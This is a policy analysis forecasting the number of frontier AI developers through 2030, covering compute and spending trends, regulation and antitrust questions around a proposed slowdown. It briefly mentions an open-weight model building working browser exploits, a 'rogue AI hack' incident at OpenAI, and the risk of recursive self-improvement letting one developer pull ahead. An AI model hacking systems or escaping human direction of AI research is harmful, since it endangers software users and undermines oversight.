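The analyst Dylan Patel makes a more specific forecast in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026). He argues that Anthropic and OpenAI earn more from each chip than anyone else, so they can outbid everyone.

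That date looks early. If Anthropic and OpenAI had 20 per cent of the world's compute at the end of 2025, and their compute quadrupled each year while the world's tripled, they would pass 50 per cent in early 2029. This result is also very sensitive to how fast the world's compute grows. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates that it has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and at that rate they would pass 50 per cent in late 2030.

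### What a bust would do

A fall in AI investment could also concentrate the market. Wheeler (2026), a former chairman of the American communications regulator, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that a bust like those of the railways could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. After the panic of 1893, many American railways went bankrupt, and bankers such as J. P. Morgan combined them into larger systems.

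Investors are already discussing this possibility. Political Wire's *What an AI Bust Could Mean for the Economy* (2026) quotes a late-November Wall Street Journal report on two weeks of sharp swings in share prices and turmoil on Nvidia's board.

A bust could help newcomers if it made chips cheap. However, *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, argues that past infrastructure busts left widespread benefits but that AI lacks the conditions for this, partly because infrastructure owners can extract money from the developers who rent from them. It names open-weight models as a possible exception, since people could keep using and improving them after their makers had failed.

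Wheeler's argument applies best to followers that depend on investors, such as Z.ai and Moonshot. Among the leaders, Anthropic and OpenAI would be in more danger than Google, which earns most of its money from other businesses. Anthropic could probably survive a bad year, because its cash and credit are about twice what it owes over the next twelve months. A longer slump could leave Google, Amazon or Microsoft buying the developers they now supply.

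### Forecasts of models above a compute threshold

Other forecasters count models instead of companies. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects the compute of each year's largest training run from hardware spending, chip performance per dollar and run length. It then uses past data to estimate how far below the largest run other models fall, and counts how many exceed a given threshold. It gives three scenarios for 2030.

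| Scenario | Cost of the largest cluster of chips | Models a year with over a tenth of the largest run's compute | Total models above 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30bn | 3 | 61 |
| Median | $200bn | 11 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1,000bn | 56 | 528 |

The middle column is the closest to a count of frontier developers. If each developer trains two or three such models a year, 11 models would mean about four or five developers. But the number of models near the frontier has not followed a clear trend, and Epoch AI's conservative figure of three is the historical median.

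*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts 103 to 306 models trained with more than 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, which looks plausible so far. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had found 33 such models, or about 14 a year since GPT-4, and 22 more that might qualify. At that rate, the total would reach about 83 by the end of 2028, so the low end of the forecast needs only a modest acceleration. The high end needs the total to grow by almost 90 per cent a year.

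The forecasts are now hard to check because leading developers often don't publish their training compute. Epoch AI estimates it from benchmark scores when it has to, but those estimates are off by an average factor of 2.2, and the method doesn't work for reasoning models.

The conservative scenario already looks too low. Anthropic's lease of Google's chips alone will cover $34.5 billion of equipment, more than the scenario projects for the largest cluster in 2030, though Anthropic will spread its chips over several sites.

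These counts are a poor guide to the number of developers. The 33 models on Epoch AI's list came from 12 developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. The threshold also soon falls far below the frontier. The largest run on the list, for xAI's Grok-3 in early 2025, used 4.6 × 10^26 operations. If the largest runs kept growing 4.6-fold a year, as Epoch AI assumed, a model at the threshold of 10^25 operations would use about one sixteen-thousandth of the largest run's compute by the end of 2028. The number of models above the threshold could therefore reach 300 even as the number of frontier developers fell to two.

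### When spending has to slow

You puts Anthropic's compute spending at almost $40 billion a year, growing fourfold annually. The table below extends that trend and compares it with two limits, in billions of dollars:

- **Revenue** starts at four times Anthropic's third-quarter figure and either triples or doubles each year.
- **World investment** is total annual spending on AI chips and data centres. Bogaart and colleagues expect it to pass $1 trillion in 2027, and the table then raises it by 70 per cent a year, the recent growth rate at the big cloud companies.

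To compare a rental bill with investment, we need to know how much equipment the rent pays for. A gigawatt of chips and buildings costs about $45 billion. Anthropic's lease costs about $7 billion a year plus interest for the chips, so $10 billion a year is a reasonable guess for both chips and buildings. Each extra $1 billion of annual rent then requires about $4.5 billion of chips and buildings.

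| Autumn | Compute spending | Revenue if it triples | Revenue if it doubles | New equipment needed that year | World investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 40 | 68 | 68 | | |
| 2027 | 160 | 204 | 136 | 540 | 1,000 |
| 2028 | 640 | 612 | 272 | 2,160 | 1,700 |
| 2029 | 2,560 | 1,836 | 544 | 8,640 | 2,900 |
| 2030 | 10,240 | 5,508 | 1,088 | 34,560 | 4,900 |

Fourfold growth could last until autumn 2027 if Anthropic took about half of the world's new equipment. In the following year, Anthropic would need more than the world's entire new supply. If rent were $15 billion per gigawatt, each dollar would rent less equipment, but Anthropic would still need 85 per cent of it. OpenAI, which plans to spend about $50 billion on compute this year, would have to share the rest with everyone else. The trend therefore has to slow by 2028.

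Comparing compute spending with revenue gives a similar date. If revenue triples every year, compute spending overtakes it in autumn 2028, and if revenue doubles every year, this happens in 2027. In the tripling case, investors could cover the $28 billion gap, but a year later the gap would be $724 billion. According to *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Anthropic says it needs "significant" revenue growth to meet its obligations.

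Falling prices don't loosen these limits. The price customers pay for an existing level of performance has fallen 13-fold a year, but the cost of training the next frontier model has risen over the same period because developers spend any savings on a bigger model.

AI progress can continue even if spending grows more slowly. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that the largest models of 2030 could use about 1,000 times as much compute as those of 2025 and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Spending can grow more slowly than compute because chips become about 30 per cent more cost-effective each year. According to Epoch AI, the most credible reasons for a break in the trend are a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation, shortages of chips or power, and the automation of research.

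### The range for each count

The growth of spending and the followers' lag affect the three counts differently.

| Count | Late 2026 | Most likely in 2030 | Plausible range in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers at the frontier | 3 | 3 | 1–5 |
| Developers within a year of it | At least 10 | 6–9 | 4–14 |
| Equal-sized firms, by revenue | 2.3–3.3 | 3 | 1.5–6 |

In a growing market, the square-root formula should compare this year's research spending with next year's sales. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together have sales of perhaps $145 billion a year, using the same invented $40 billion for Google as before. If that total triples next year and each company spends about $40 billion a year on everything except serving customers, the frontier market supports √(435/40) = 3.3 firms. There are three now, which is encouraging but could easily be luck.

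The next table applies the formula to 2030, with different growth rates for revenue and research spending over the whole period.

| | Research grows 1.5× a year | 2× | 2.5× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue grows 1.5× a year | 2.3 firms | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 2× | 4.8 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 2.5× | 8.4 | 4.7 | 3.0 |

When revenue and research spending grow at the same rate, the forecast varies much less, from 2.3 firms at 1.5-fold growth to 3.0 at 2.5-fold. The extreme results occur only if one outgrows the other for four years in a row. That is unlikely if companies set research budgets to match the sales they expect, as Sutton's theory says. A range of two to four firms therefore covers most ordinary outcomes. Five firms would probably require a company such as Meta or Amazon to fund frontier development from its other profits.

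**Within a year of the frontier.** In 2025, Z.ai spent about as much on research compute as Anthropic had 21 months earlier, yet it ended up only six or seven months behind in cybersecurity. Imitation therefore seems to have cut the lag in capability to roughly a third of the lag in spending. If that ratio holds, a developer will need the research budget that a leader had 36 months earlier, in autumn 2027, to be 12 months behind in autumn 2030.

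Being only 12 months behind in 2030 will be expensive. The table shows how much a developer would need to spend each year to do it, in billions of dollars. It starts from $18 billion, the midpoint of the roughly $12 billion to $24 billion a year that Anthropic now spends on research compute.

| Growth of the leader's research compute | Imitation gets easier (4 to 1) | Stays the same (3 to 1) | Gets harder (2 to 1) |
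|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7× a year | 18 | 31 | 52 |
| 2.5× a year | 18 | 45 | 113 |
| 4× until autumn 2027, then 2.5× | 18 | 72 | 180 |

By the same rule, a developer 12 months behind today needs to spend what a leader spent in autumn 2023. Anthropic's entire compute bill that year was $433 million, about a hundredth of the central figure of $45 billion. Followers' costs depend on what leaders spent earlier, so the leaders' surge in spending from 2024 to 2027 will raise them over the next few years even if the leaders slow down.

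To spend $45 billion a year on research compute, Moonshot would have to grow its revenue of about $1 billion a year 2.6-fold annually for four years and spend all of it on that compute. Chinese developers have recently grown faster than that, so this isn't impossible, but most start-ups would need very large investments. Companies with large profits elsewhere, such as Meta, Amazon, ByteDance and Alibaba, are more likely to stay within a year of the frontier, although the Chinese ones would also need enough chips. Adding one or two start-ups to these four and the three leaders gives eight or nine developers, and losing some of the Chinese firms gives six or seven.

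The estimate is based on one company and one skill, and a better distillation method could make it far too pessimistic. At a ratio of four to one, most of the current followers could probably stay close, and a few newcomers might join them.

The followers' lag matters most in the forecast by revenue. Suppose three equal leaders and seven equal followers compete in one market, as in Sutton's model.

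| Followers' quality per dollar, compared with the leaders' | Followers' combined share of sales | Equal-sized firms |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 51% | 8.5 |
| 80% | 30% | 5.6 |
| 70% | 8% | 3.5 |
| 67% or less | 0% | 3.0 |

If Google earns $40 billion, the six Chinese firms earn about 7 per cent of the revenue, so the 70 per cent row best matches today's market. Moonshot has recently averaged about five months behind. If the quality gap shrinks in line with the lag, followers would have to average about three months behind to reach the 80 per cent row. The model leaves out the partly separate market for cheap AI models, which lets followers survive with smaller shares than the model allows.

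A shortage of compute would also help followers, because the leaders couldn't serve every customer while it lasted. In June, Bogaart and colleagues reported an estimate that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year and supply only three- to fourfold.

### AI research and a single leader

All these ranges assume that the leaders improve at about the same speed. One leader could pull away if its models greatly sped up its own research, which is the main reason the range for the frontier starts at one.

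A lag in months understates a lead when progress is speeding up. Suppose a leader is five months ahead of its nearest rival when its AI doubles the speed of its research. After a year, it has made 24 months' worth of progress at the old pace. If the rival still works at the old speed, the gap has grown from five months of progress to 17. But outsiders who measured the lag by when the leader first reached the rival's current level would get only 8.5 months.

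If the rival gets equally good research agents five months after the leader, the gap doubles to ten months of progress after a year and then stops growing. A single jump in research speed therefore enlarges the lead without making it permanent. For the gap to keep growing, either each improvement must speed up the next by enough to outweigh the rising difficulty of research, or the leader must keep its best agents to itself.

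The lead would then become harder to reverse, because rivals that lost sales to a much better product could no longer pay for research on the same scale. You and Bye describe a similar loop, in which better AI brings in more revenue, which buys the compute to make AI better still.

This seems unlikely to happen soon. The three leaders are close together, so they'd probably all speed up at about the same time. Experiments also need chips, which more agents can't supply. And Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that each point of capability adds about 9 per cent to research effort, still below the 15 per cent at which progress would speed up without extra people or chips. But the estimate has been rising, and few measurements are published, so nobody outside the companies would know quickly if it passed 15 per cent.

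A reliable estimate above 15 per cent at one developer, with its rivals still well below, would change this forecast more than anything else. Outsiders will probably see indirect signs first. One would be a developer's lead over the other two, measured in capability rather than months, growing over several consecutive releases. Another would be the leader turning away paying customers to free up chips for its own research. Dylan Patel expects leading developers to shift compute from inference to training as AI gets closer to improving itself. If a developer did this while demand was still growing quickly, it would suggest that the company valued its next model more than the lost revenue.

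## What the number of developers means for oversight

If about three organisations are building frontier models in 2030, a regulator could keep inspectors at all of them. Watching the six to nine developers likely to be within a year of the frontier would be much harder, since some will be in China and some will publicly release their models' weights. How much a regulator can do about either group depends on what keeps other developers out.

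### Where oversight can act

When compute limits entry, governments can act through the few companies that supply it. ASML alone makes the lithography machines for the most advanced chips, TSMC makes nearly all of the chips, and a few cloud companies rent them out. Export controls already work through these suppliers. A government could also require cloud companies to check who their customers are and report very large training runs, as the US Commerce Department proposed for foreign customers in January 2024.

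Suppose an H100 can do 10^15 operations a second and a developer gets 40 per cent of that in practice. A training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law, would then need about 32,000 H100s for 90 days and cost about $140 million at $2 per chip-hour. Few customers rent that many chips, so a cloud company could easily spot one that did. A run of 10^25 operations, the European threshold, would cost only about $14 million. Many start-ups could afford that, so cloud companies would have many more customers to report.

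Google, Amazon and Microsoft also develop AI models, so a duty to report on customers would give them a legal reason to collect information about their rivals. Anthropic already lists this kind of exposure as a risk in its S-1. Reporting by cloud companies would also miss developers that own their chips. Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has enough chips, on paper, to complete a run of 10^26 operations in about five weeks.

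If capital is the bottleneck, regulators can concentrate on the few companies able to raise it. Securities law already provides some oversight. Securities law, not an AI law, required Anthropic's S-1, which gave the most detailed public account of a frontier developer's spending. But these filings describe risks to shareholders, and OpenAI doesn't have to make them because it is still private.

If capability spreads through open weights, published methods and people changing jobs, a regulator has almost nothing to control. Nobody can recall GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that built working attacks on Firefox for about $1,000 each. Regulators can still get early warning from the leading developers. If tests on a leader's model reveal dangerous hacking skill, software companies have perhaps six months to fix their products before anyone can download a model with the same skill.

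### Who the rules cover

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model that took more than 10^25 operations to train is presumed to pose a systemic risk, and its developer has two weeks to notify the European Commission. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can add models below the threshold, for instance because many businesses use them. Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks they find, protect the weights from theft and report serious incidents, even if they release the weights openly. These duties took effect in August 2025. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide revenue. For Anthropic, 3 per cent of revenue for the first nine months of 2026 would be about $1 billion.

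California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*. It applies to anyone who has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. These developers must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The largest fine is $1 million per violation, the amount Anthropic spent on compute every 13 minutes in the third quarter.

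Legislators narrowed the bill several times. According to one California Assembly analysis, a committee added a revenue test of $100 million to spare small start-ups. According to a later Assembly analysis, further concessions to opponents raised the test to $500 million, excluded models below the compute threshold and dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030.

The law also sets a high bar for a catastrophe, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that in its first year the law did not apply to a hacking incident at OpenAI, and the high bar probably helps explain why. Scott Wiener, the state senator who sponsored both SB 53 and a broader bill that the governor vetoed, called this gap a mistake.

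Followers can fall outside the law in several ways. The revenue test uses the previous year's revenue, so it misses companies that grow quickly. Z.ai earned far too little in 2025 to count in 2026, but its annualized revenue rose more than twentyfold between January and August. If that growth was steady and revenue stays level for the rest of the year, Z.ai will earn about $900 million in 2026 and meet the revenue test in 2027. For the law to apply, it would still need to have trained a large enough model, and California would struggle to enforce the law against a company in Beijing.

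Compute thresholds also miss efficient developers. DeepSeek reported that the final run for V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours. On the same assumptions as before, that is about 4 × 10^24 operations, less than half the European threshold and a twenty-fifth of California's. Distillation widens this gap in coverage, because California counts the compute a developer uses to modify an existing model but not the compute a rival used to train the model the developer copied.

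Counting affiliates' revenue brings some small developers back above the revenue threshold. *California SB 53* (2025) defines affiliates as companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that share an owner with it. SpaceX's revenue therefore counts for xAI, which it owns. Amazon's revenue probably wouldn't count for Anthropic, in which it has a minority investment, though Steptoe suggests that affiliates could include major investors.

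Other states have followed California. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws in New York and Illinois, which also rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. It argues that transparency is the right place to start because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

Congress may yet replace these laws, though it had passed no general law on frontier AI by early December 2026. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a three-year freeze on state laws (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). In return, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would face audits twice a year (Tech Times, 2026, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*). House Democrats rejected the bill within hours. In September,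 Senate negotiators drafted a bill that would let the government block unsafe models and would also override state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

President Trump chose a voluntary White House accord, which six companies signed on 29 September. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026) names the companies as Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia, and reports that the White House was considering making the terms binding. For now, the terms amount to "police yourselves", as Basu (2026) puts it in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Neither Amazon nor any Chinese developer signed.

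### Companies or models?

Whether the European and Californian laws apply depends first on the size of a single training run. A government could instead regulate any company that spends more than a certain amount on AI research. The duties would then cover how the company works, including its security, how it monitors its own AI agents, and whether staff can safely report dangers.

Frontier developers use only a minority of their research compute for final training runs. Some of the most serious risks arise before a model is on sale, when its developer may already be using it for research, so a rule that applies from release would come months too late for those risks.

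Research spending also separates leaders from followers better than the size of a training run. In 2025, a threshold of $1 billion a year for R&D compute would have covered Anthropic but not MiniMax or Z.ai, which spent about $366 million. Like any fixed threshold, it would need updating, since Z.ai would pass it in 2026 if its research compute tripled each year.

A spending test misses many developers that release open weights, and nobody can withdraw a model once its weights are public. One answer is to place duties on the biggest spenders and also require any developer about to release weights to test the model for dangerous abilities. The result of such a test is far easier to dispute than a count of operations, and someone has to pay for the test. But it would catch a distilled model, which neither a spending rule nor a compute threshold can do reliably.

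### Regulating many firms and regulating two

The FDA deals with hundreds of drug companies. A company needs the agency's permission to test a new drug on people, and it must submit its trial results before it can sell the drug. The FDA therefore follows a drug for years, and its reviewers can compare it with many others. They are also freer to reject an application because most drug classes have more than one seller, and one rejection rarely threatens patients' supply or a large company's survival.

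The drug industry still has some influence over the FDA. Companies pay fees that cover most of the cost of its drug reviews, and in return the agency agrees to targets for how quickly it decides. A regulator funded this way by three AI developers would depend on each of them far more than the FDA depends on any one drug company.

The FDA aims to review an ordinary drug application in about ten months, which would be much too slow for AI. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, version 5.1 by September and version 5.2 in November. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei also describes politics as slow. Approval before sale need not take as long for AI as it does for drugs, because tests on software can run much faster than trials on patients, but a review would be useless if the model were replaced before it finished.

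The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has only one large domestic maker of airliners to regulate, Boeing, and authorises Boeing employees to do much of the checking on its behalf because Boeing has more engineers who understand a new design. Before the 737 MAX crashes, about 1,500 Boeing employees worked in this programme, overseen by an FAA office of around 45 staff. Air travel became extremely safe under delegation, so the practice can work, but it depends on the manufacturer telling the regulator what it knows.

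Boeing's 737 MAX had software that pushed the plane's nose down when a single sensor indicated that it was climbing too steeply. During development, Boeing widened the conditions under which the software could act, but didn't tell the FAA staff who decided on pilot training. The software contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people. In 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA.

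Competition helped create the problem. In 2010, Airbus announced a version of its A320 with more efficient engines, and Boeing responded by updating the 737, which was quicker than designing a new aircraft. Boeing wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to fly the new one without simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if they needed it. This weakens the argument that a market with few AI developers would be calmer and more careful, because two companies can compete as hard as ten when each customer one loses goes to the other.

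Airlines couldn't easily switch to Airbus after the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, because Airbus already had years of orders to fill. Regulators grounded the aircraft for 20 months in the United States, but they couldn't realistically have closed Boeing. Suspending an AI model should be easier, since many customers can move to another developer in days. It would become harder if institutions such as governments and hospitals built essential services around one developer's model.

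Foreign regulators provided a check on the FAA. China and the European Union grounded the 737 MAX before the United States did, and Europe carried out its own review before letting it fly again. With three frontier developers, all American, a European regulator with its own technical staff could play a similar role, but it would have to make its own assessments rather than rely on those American officials had already accepted.

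AI regulators will also struggle to hire enough experts. Anthropic's average employee costs almost $1.3 million a year, which no public agency can match. California relies on the developers' expertise instead. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, describes an approach in which the state lets developers design their own safety practices and then checks what they say about them. The report recommends that California build up its capacity to evaluate models, because otherwise the state would mostly have to trust the developers.

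The careers of contributors to the Carnegie report show how small the pool of experts is. Since working on it, one has joined Anthropic, another OpenAI and a third the California agency that receives incident reports. There's nothing improper in this, and regulators gain from hiring people who know the subject. But officials who expect their next job to be at one of three companies have a reason not to antagonize those companies.

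### The power of a few developers

The main advantage of having few developers is that they are more likely to all keep an agreement. If each developer has a 90 per cent chance of honouring a commitment, independently of the others, the chance that all of them honour it is 73 per cent with three developers and 35 per cent with ten. Inspectors can also get to know three companies much better than ten.

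But those three companies can also resist oversight. They know more about the technology than the regulator does, and the government may need their models for its own work. They can raise prices for customers who have built their software around one model. They can decide which rivals and researchers get access to their best models, which matters more when followers learn by copying those models. Having more followers limits the leaders' power over prices, but limits their influence on government much less.

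Legal scholars disagree about how urgent this is. Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman favour early action, such as regulating AI companies' prices, creating public alternatives and imposing democratic governance. Goldstein and Salib (2026) respond in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* that the best policy for now is to do nothing. They think followers will keep competing with the leaders indefinitely, because followers can train models almost as good for a fraction of the cost. They also think some market power is useful, because profits pay for innovation.

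The argument about price controls is a good one. In the Cournot model, a cap that halved profit margins would cut the number of firms that can cover their research costs by 29 per cent, from five to about three and a half, so a rule against market power could leave fewer companies in the market. Confidence in companies that trail the leaders is harder to justify, because the cost of staying within a year of the frontier is likely to rise steeply by 2030. Competition between sellers also doesn't protect the public from a developer that uses its best model only internally.

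### Slowing down without breaking competition law

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay calling for slower development of frontier models. Within nine hours, Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, had endorsed its direction, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). This is a strong example of how easily a few developers can coordinate, and of why competition lawyers worry when they do.

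A week later, Loupia reported in *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* (2026) that American specialists feared an unlawful agreement between competitors. By 20 September, four people who subscribed to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini had filed a proposed class action (Slashdot, *Lawsuit Says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI And Google Made Illegal Agreement*, 2026). The suit accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of coordinating to slow AI development, which could harm paying subscribers (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

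The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, bans agreements between competitors that restrain trade, and courts are especially strict about agreements to limit output. Safety is a weak defence for such agreements. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court held that anyone who thinks competition itself is harmful in some industry should take the argument to Congress.

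The subscribers still have to prove that the companies made an agreement. Altman's message, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", expresses an opinion, and a company that decides on its own to slow down breaks no competition law. Companies can also lobby together for a law that would slow all of them. They would face much more legal risk if they privately agreed on dates or on the size of their next training runs, as an effective slowdown would probably require.

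Congress could exempt safety agreements from competition law, as some in the industry have asked. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance whether it would challenge a particular plan, but its answer wouldn't stop private lawsuits. A law that directly set the pace of AI development would be legally safest for the companies, because they would be complying with a government requirement rather than an agreement with each other.

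Much of the opposition has come from people who think a slowdown would protect the leaders. Allyn (2026), in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, reports critics' fear that it would strengthen the largest developers just as many others are trying to catch up. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, the call for a slowdown was "just another bid for regulatory capture". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow.

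Sutton's theory makes this objection precise. In the earlier example, five firms each make an operating profit of $4 billion a year and spend all of it on research. If they agree to halve their research spending, their products stay equally good relative to one another, so each firm keeps its customers and has $2 billion a year left over. Customers get worse products at the same price. But the profits would attract newcomers, because the market has room for seven firms when each spends only $2 billion on research. The original five therefore keep their gains only if something stops others from entering.

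Whether a slowdown protects the leaders therefore depends on its design. The table shows how four designs affect a follower five months behind.

| Form of slowdown | Effect on the follower | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders pause for six weeks and followers carry on | The gap shrinks to about three and a half months | Followers |
| Everyone has the same ceiling on training compute | The gap closes once the follower can afford the ceiling | Followers |
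| Everyone's compute may grow by the same percentage each year | The gap in compute never closes | Leaders |
| Every developer needs an expensive licence | The follower may have to leave | Leaders |

Amodei published his detailed proposals in late November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The law he outlines would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and would place evaluators inside each developer with much the same access as its employees. It would also limit the speed of AI development to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over AI research entirely, and govern the pace of the frontier in general. He rejects a complete pause as neither feasible nor desirable. The law could follow any of the designs in the table, depending on whom the speed limit covers and how legislators set it.

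Amodei answers the charge of self-interest by saying that Anthropic has acted first and made sacrifices to do so. It has let in outside evaluators and delayed the start of its next big training run by at least six weeks. He also says it has given up revenue, and parts of its lead, many times. That makes the proposal look less like a trick, since a company seeking protection would normally wait for the rule before complying with it. But the sacrifice was small. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days.

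Karpf, in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), notes that Amodei was not concerned enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public, while Altman said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Karpf also objects to a comparison between outside evaluators and bank supervisors. Banks listen to their supervisors because the government can punish them, but nobody can yet punish a developer for ignoring its evaluators. This second criticism is stronger because it would hold even if Amodei's motives were perfect. It also supports the kind of law he is asking for, which has so far been poorly received outside Anthropic, according to Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*.

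Chinese developers limit how long an American slowdown could last. Amodei wrote in September that it could last only as long as the American lead, because otherwise projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead. Judging by released models, that lead is only a few months, though the leaders may have better models that they haven't released. A slowdown may be able to last longer than the lead, because followers move fast partly by copying leaders, and Chinese developers have far fewer chips. If the leaders stopped for six months, Moonshot would probably catch up, but to pull ahead it would have to pay for experiments that it has so far been able to skip.
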